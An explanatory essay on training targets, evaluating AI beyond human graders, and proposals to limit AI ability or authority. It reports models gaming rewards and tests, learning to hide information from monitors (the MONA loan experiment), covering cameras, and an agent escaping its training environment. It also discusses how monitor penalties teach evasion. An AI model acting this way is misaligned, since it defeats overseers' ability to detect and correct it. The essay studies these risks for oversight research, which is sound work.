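These results show that the mechanism works in settings designed to reward cheating. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the coding test the researchers left the model room to improve by telling it that it was a bad programmer. The loan result is also complicated by one run in which they mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. The monitor's penalty therefore did not cause the concealment in that run, though the model clearly learned to use the information it hid.

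MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that lists the expected test answers. It also fails if the approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided next, the hidden nationality reappeared. MONA reduces performance as well. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, would have been hard to learn this way, since experts at first took it for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could still do only limited harm. They advised closer monitoring first, and meant MONA for systems whose tricks people can no longer detect.

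### The case for measured results

Silver and Sutton would consider moves like that one too much to give up. They argue that people have nearly used up the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that such data cannot contain a theorem nobody has found. Imitation may also preserve errors that everyone shares. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

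Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from tasks that a computer can check. AlphaProof, which learned mostly from proofs it had generated itself, was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton say it proved theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its language model R1 had developed advanced problem-solving strategies through reinforcement learning, writing that "we simply provide it with the right incentives". AlphaGo Zero had already developed advanced strategies for Go through reinforcement learning.

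But tasks differ in how much a check covers. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so an AI system is rewarded only if it proves the theorem, provided that the theorem is stated correctly. A set of ten tests accepts any computer program that passes them, even if it fails on other inputs. DeepMind's coding experiment also rewarded a language model for passing an automatic check, and training made the model better at passing the check while its programs stayed poor.

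Older systems exploited their rewards in similar ways. Carey lists simulated creatures that evolved to move fast by growing long legs and falling over, and swimmers that got free energy from errors in the simulated physics. In the pinball game, a program can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely.

A developer can fix such a trick by changing the reward, but only if someone notices it. Penalising whatever a monitor catches is riskier, because the system may learn to avoid the monitor instead. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. It is safer to keep some checks out of training and use them only to test the finished system.

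Silver and Sutton accept that systems acting alone over long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make them harder to interpret. They also note that reinforcement learning first succeeded in simulators with one precise reward, and did not extend to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They expect broader systems to handle such problems, with users correcting the reward along the way. User correction works for a fitness program that sets too hard a run, because the user can complain the next day, but it is a poor safeguard against an error that nobody can undo.

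### Matching the target to the task

Measured results are the best target when they arrive soon enough to train on and cover what people care about. If the system shares its environment with people, it should stay close to what they expect, because they rely on predicting each other's behavior. If errors are irreversible, the system cannot learn by trial and error on the real task, and its worst action may matter more than its average one. A task can move up the table when someone finds a better way to measure results or builds a realistic simulator.

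| Can anyone measure the outcome? | Do people share the environment? | Are errors reversible? | Suggested target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, fully | No | Yes | Measured results | Formal proofs |
| Yes, fully | Yes | Yes | Results, with a penalty for unusual behaviour | Hanabi with strangers |
| Mostly | Yes | No | Copying combined with rewards, in simulation | Driving |
| Yes, but slowly | No | No | The best of the options that people often choose, followed by a trial | Sepsis treatment |
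| Only by asking people | Yes | Yes | Human judges, preferably after they have seen the result | Tutoring |
| Only by asking people | No | Yes | Human judges, with experts checking a sample closely | Summaries of long documents |
| No | Either | No | Steps that a supervisor endorses in advance, or plain copying | A program that controls a company's bank account |

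## Testing a system that outperforms its graders

Many of those training targets depend on people judging a system's work, and so do most tests of the finished system. This works while the judges know more than the system, but once they know less, they start marking good answers wrong. If 3% of a test's official answers are mistaken, a perfect system scores 97%, and one that scores 99% has probably learned some of the mistakes.

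As a system improves, graders miss a growing share of its errors, because the obvious ones disappear first. Suppose a grader catches every obvious error and no subtle ones. In 1,000 answers, an early system makes 180 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, so the grader reports an error rate of 18% when the true rate is 20%. A later system makes five obvious errors and the same 20 subtle ones. The grader now reports 0.5%, which is only a fifth of the true rate of 2.5%.

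Eventually scores stop rising. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a question separates the best systems from each other:

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z).$$

Here $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best current systems, and $\phi$ is largest when the two are equal. The term $z$ runs from 0 to 1 and increases if the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. A question can't distinguish between systems if they all get it right or all get it wrong. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, and describes these scores as the limit of what the tests can measure.

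Experts can write harder questions, but this takes a lot of time. *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 research tasks took more than 31,000 hours of human work, an average of over 500 hours each. The best of the 18 systems tested scored 51.6 out of 100 when it had to choose its own method, so the test can still measure improvement. Old questions can also hide important progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that researchers can no longer learn anything about new models from many biology tasks. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are thought to be the most relevant to real dangers, so an average over the whole test would understate them.

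### Letting events decide

Forecasts don't need an expert grader, because anyone can check them against what happens. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The higher the probability a team gave to the actual outcome, the more points it scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question.

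| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The summer lead is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the bots could really be 6 points better or the professionals 6.5. The two teams are tied only in the sense that nobody can tell which is ahead. With a non-inferiority margin of 5 points, the bots would have failed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 2 points, Metaculus would need about 20 times as many questions. (Individual people still did well. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.)

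The ForecastBench test compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, with an average squared error of 0.081 against 0.101 for the model GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 the best models had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on adjusting for differences between the questions the humans and the models answered.

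Forecasters can also score well by copying other people's predictions. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price would have outscored most of them without any judgement of its own.

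Waiting for outcomes has other limits. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2040 in time to decide whether to rely on the program that made it. One event is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was sound, so a useful test needs many questions. A forecast can also change the outcome, as when a warning that a bridge will collapse leads a city to close it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has no such delay. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof that no mathematician understands, so it can test a system that is far better than any human grader.

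People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless translation of a theorem may be false, or true for an uninteresting reason. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, even an absurd one, and Lean will accept the proof. A one-page statement is much easier to read than a 300-page proof, but the definitions it relies on can also be long. Mathematicians also have to decide which theorems are worth proving, and find ideas in the proofs that they can use elsewhere.

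### Looking for contradictions

A grader who can't tell whether either of two answers is right can sometimes still see that they can't both be right. For example, if a program gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turn this into a general test. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and check whether the system's answers are related in the same way. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

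They first tested the superhuman chess program Leela, which rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position should barely affect its rating.

| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.1 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
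| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but they exposed blunders. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it put the chance at 0%, because White could force checkmate. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues looked deliberately for bad positions instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many severe failures. The attacks on KataGo also showed that testers may never see a superhuman program's worst mistakes in ordinary play.

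The forecasting test used 380 questions and two language models of 2023. The table shows how often each model strongly violated a rule.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities, such as sporting records, move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
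| Probabilities obey Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid B)P(B) = P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The result in the last row looks worse than it is because the threshold for Bayes' rule is stricter. In the first two rows, a violation counts as strong if the probabilities are off by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the discrepancy first, so anything over 0.04 counts. GPT-4's improvement on the other rules is therefore easier to interpret than its failure on Bayes' rule.

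In law, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after altering the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. They also tested a model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When they reworded the fact it gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

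Passing such tests proves much less than failing them. A program that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies the first two rules and Bayes' rule, and a judge who refuses everyone bail is consistent. Repairing one kind of contradiction also may not repair others, which is another reason to keep some checks out of training. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

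### Asking whether people would accept the work

Much work has no later event or formal rule to settle its quality, but somebody has to decide whether to use it. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a test based on that decision. A change to a program succeeds if the maintainer responsible for the code would merge it. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

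Maintainer approval is a stricter standard than passing automatic tests, since a maintainer can reject working code that nobody will be able to read or extend. It also depends on the maintainer's taste. A maintainer might reject a better design because its style is unfamiliar, so the reasons for a rejection are worth recording.

No model met the standard for Epoch AI's own employees in the group's November 2026 test, but the scores still distinguished between models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so Epoch could not have relied on them to do the grading.

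Epoch's staff know these tasks well, and the models' work is still below their standard, so their grades are informative. If most of the work starts to pass, the pass rate will be a poor measure of further improvement, and some of the remaining rejections may be the graders' mistakes.

### Judging research proposals

A research proposal is harder to grade than code, because its value depends on work that nobody has done yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer:

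1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. The team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. After a limit on how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

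Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the rest were close to chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

With so few pairs, the 77% and the 60% each have a margin of error of about 10 points. The true margins are wider, because one proposal can appear in ten pairs. The 60% is also the best result of 19 models, so it may be partly luck. The gap between people and models is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

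The meaning of the gap is less clear. The correct answer is one researcher's opinion, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever they were wrong. The researchers also agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the selection, barely more often than chance. They had about six minutes per proposal for their first scores. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

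But the models made errors that superior taste cannot explain. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, the kind of contradiction Fluri's team looks for. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. For now, people seem to judge these proposals better than models do, though still not very well.

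Here too, researchers have tried using later events instead of opinions. *TastyBench* ranks 38 papers by how many citations a month they gained in their first 15 months, but cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) checks whether models anticipate what a research community goes on to publish, and warns that a good idea may be one that nobody pursued. To help test that possibility, experts who did not know the source of each idea judged AI proposals that matched no human paper and human papers that matched no AI proposal. They found the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed, so the models' choices probably were not just good ideas that nobody had pursued.

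AI does better at research when the result is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods reduced them significantly. *TASTE* tests something closer to choosing which faults are worth benchmarking.

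### Testing people and AI together

All these tests grade what the system does alone. Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure what a person and an AI system achieve together. They warn that solo tests can lower wages and widen inequality by encouraging systems that replace workers. Solo tests also give little credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn. And they can underestimate danger, since misuse involves a person as well as a system. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly propose measuring how much AI increases a user's ability to cause harm.

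As a first experiment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving programmers real problems from open-source projects. Some would work alone and others would work with an AI system, either live or by exchanging drafts. The system would also work alone. Researchers would count solved problems and check whether people were right to accept or overrule the system's suggestions. They would also test people's unaided skill before and afterwards, to see whether they had learned anything from the help.

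The evidence on teams of people and AI is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people working with AI assessed systematic reviews with 89 to 96% accuracy, better than either did alone. In another study, non-experts wrote better when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when it wrote the first draft, because they stuck too closely to it. A review found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. Bansal and colleagues showed that making an AI system more accurate can make its team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong.

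A team can also do worse than its AI system would alone. Suppose the system gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a person overrules it ten times. If she corrects three of its five errors but changes seven right answers to wrong ones, the team gets 91. Overruling helps only if she is right more than half the time. If the system gets 99 right, someone who overrules it ten times can be right at most once. The doctors in the sepsis experiment did much better than the advice they saw, but that advice was considerably worse than their own decisions.

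The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues seems to follow from this arithmetic. When a system is much better than its user, the easiest way to raise the team's score is for the user to stop interfering, which is the replacement of people that they hope to avoid. Their additional measures, such as the user's skill and sense of control, would reveal this, but someone would still have to decide how much performance to give up for them. They would keep solo tests, which they agree a driverless car needs, and use them for quick screening, followed by simulated users during development and real people before release. That is sensible for a system that people will work with, but if a system will run unattended, a high team score could hide errors that the user caught during the test.

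Testing a team still requires a grader, but it can show how good the graders are. A developer could plant known errors in a system's work and count how many a person finds alone, how many an AI checker finds alone, and how many they find together. Comparing these counts would show whether the checker helps the person or makes her less careful. We would still learn little about how well they catch errors that nobody understands well enough to plant.

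## Proposals to limit how far AI may exceed people

If people can no longer judge a system's work, one response is to stop making it more capable until they can. OpenAI wants the whole industry to agree to this. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's November post, in which Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control an AI system "vastly beyond our understanding", even if its goals matched theirs completely. The limits they propose would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

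Constantin notes that the OpenAI post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The post does tie the first limit to a condition, that people can still monitor what models do, so the Canadian writer Stephen Downes is too dismissive when he calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But the proposal still needs a test for that condition and a number for the limit.

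A limit based on human abilities also depends on whether those abilities include what people can do with AI tools. If they do, every better model raises the limit on the next one. That would be reasonable if the tools helped people check AI systems, but not if they only helped people produce more.

### What perplexity measures

The number OpenAI suggests is *perplexity*, which measures how well a language model predicts text and which the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate the *log-perplexity*, also called the loss, by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

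Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is

$$\frac{0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08}{3} = 1.39,$$

and the perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI measures this on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. It tests each model after *pretraining*, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026) published the results on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to argue for a shared measure. The table uses the values in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the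 correct token.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Small improvements on this scale can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do. Pachocki says he does not know what the next abilities will be. He proposes that companies agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI. He expects the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble to become less reliable, and he gives a successor to them as an example of such a milestone.

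There may be little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Falling from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 would take around three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. The new rate is uncertain, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

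### People are poor at predicting the next word

OpenAI wants to limit AI "relative to people", so it helps to know how well people perform. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments to measure how well people predict the next token.

In one study, 60 people guessed each next token in passages from the web. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average, while GPT-3 got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still got only 26 to 32% right. People did badly partly because tokens are unfamiliar units, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

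Perplexity is harder to measure in people, because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. The researchers instead showed 54 people the start of a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one from a small language model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They combined the answers into an estimate of human perplexity. The method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and the study covered only 120 passages. The method also tends to underestimate perplexity, which makes people look better than they are, but they still did worse than GPT-2-large, a 2019 model.

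AI exceeded people at predicting the next word years before anyone proposed a limit, when it was still worse than they were at answering questions and writing code. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may predict well because they store more general knowledge than a person does, and may still plan badly. People also rarely need to guess someone else's exact next word, so they have little reason to be good at it.

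*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) notes that lowering a model's perplexity, which means making it better at predicting the next word, does not necessarily bring its predictions closer to human readers' expectations.

The comparison with IQ is therefore misleading, because an IQ score places someone relative to other people, while a log-perplexity of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't show how a model compares with people. Companies could still use perplexity to decide when to stop, but they would need other tests to find out what a model at that level does better than people, and by how much. The monitoring condition is better tied to human ability because it depends directly on what people can follow.

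### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

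One is that it misses whatever a model learns afterwards. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index. The index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's curve supports the point, since Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between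 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

Companies can also influence the number. Developers normally want a good score on a test, but under a limit they would benefit from a bad one. A company could exclude code that resembles the test from training. The model would then predict the test less well but lose little that customers care about. Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar objection in reply to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought that most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate.

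Honestly reported scores can also mislead, because log-perplexity per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a word a 1 in 16 chance. One treats the word as a single token and gets a log-perplexity of 2.77. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a 1 in 4 chance, and gets 1.39. Their predictions are equally good, but the second model appears much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to any fixed limit than they should. Measuring loss per character would correct for this, but the published figures still wouldn't be comparable, because each company tests its models on its own private code.

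Kaplan's third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him as saying this "may be a more dangerous path". This is plausible because systems trained on results have learned to cover cameras and hide information from monitors. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, so abilities would jump once the limit rose.

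Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" partly addresses this, because it allows a limit that combines loss with tests of the finished model. Kaplan wants such a combination, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. The two proposals are therefore closer than they first appear, and the strongest objections apply to a limit based on perplexity alone. Loss seems most useful as a warning. When it falls sharply, a company should expect new abilities and test for them before using the model.

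### Is a limit on ability a good idea?

The argument for a limit is that people can correct only the errors they can detect. In November, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote to the Prime Minister that AI abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain (reproduced in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

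This is a good reason for caution about systems that act on their own in ways nobody can check. It is a weaker reason to limit a system that proves theorems, because a proof checker works however clever the prover is. Abilities are also uneven. The same generation of models that solved famous problems in mathematics fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A single limit on general ability would stop progress even where checking is easy.

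The lost benefits could be large. If companies had agreed on a limit of 0.77, the model that began producing important mathematical results at 0.76 would have been delayed. A delay in mathematics may do little harm, but a delay in finding a medical treatment means more people die, an argument also made about delaying driverless cars. Regulators can take a bad car off the road, however, while people might be unable to regain control of an AI system that had escaped it. A long delay is worth accepting if that risk is substantial, but nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

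A temporary limit could also become permanent by accident. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing would be safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find out soon. Companies would then face growing pressure to accept weak evidence. A milestone that an outside body could test would help, but nobody has yet written one.

Enforcement is harder still. In September, an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. The company then paused work on its strongest models, which it says came at "a real competitive cost", Constantin reports. It wants common rules because a company that stops alone loses ground to the others. For the same reason, each company would be tempted to cheat, and an agreement without inspectors would depend on trust among rivals.

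Computing power might be easier to inspect. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict how much of it companies may use to make AI more capable. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, to discourage companies from relabelling that work as something else. Unlike a limit on loss, this could slow reinforcement learning and research into better methods as well as pretraining. But it would not set a maximum ability. Mowshowitz quotes someone from METR who points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, so the same allowance would produce a better model each year.

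### Limits on authority

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for a different kind of limit. He asked countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check their work. He also wants AI to serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Britain will seek agreement on these points in a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

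These proposals limit a system's *authority*, meaning what it may decide or do without a person's permission, rather than its ability. A chess program can play far better than any human and have no authority beyond the game, while a mediocre program with access to a company's bank account can transfer out all the money. Several systems already have such limits. The prescribing program in Utah may choose only from treatments approved in advance, and California's freeway ban restricts where Waymo's cars may go, however well they drive elsewhere.

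Limits on an AI system's authority keep more of its benefits than limits on its abilities, because a system can offer a better diagnosis than any doctor while the doctor and patient decide what to do with it. Limits on authority also suit systems that are better at some tasks than others, since a company can let a system act alone on one task and require permission for another.

But requiring permission offers little protection if the person giving it cannot judge the request. Someone who approves 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. With more time, she could catch a wrong account number, but she might still miss a fraud designed by a system that understands the company's finances better than she does. A capable system might also get around the restriction, as OpenAI's agent did when it escaped.

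Limits on authority work only while people can enforce them, and a large enough gap in ability could make that impossible. This is the best argument for some limit on ability too. That limit would apply when tests show that people can no longer detect or stop what a system does, regardless of the system's perplexity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting a similar measure, how well people can oversee and intervene in AI agents' actions on the company's own systems. Evaluators could test this by having an agent attempt forbidden actions in a sealed copy of those systems and counting how many the staff stop in time.
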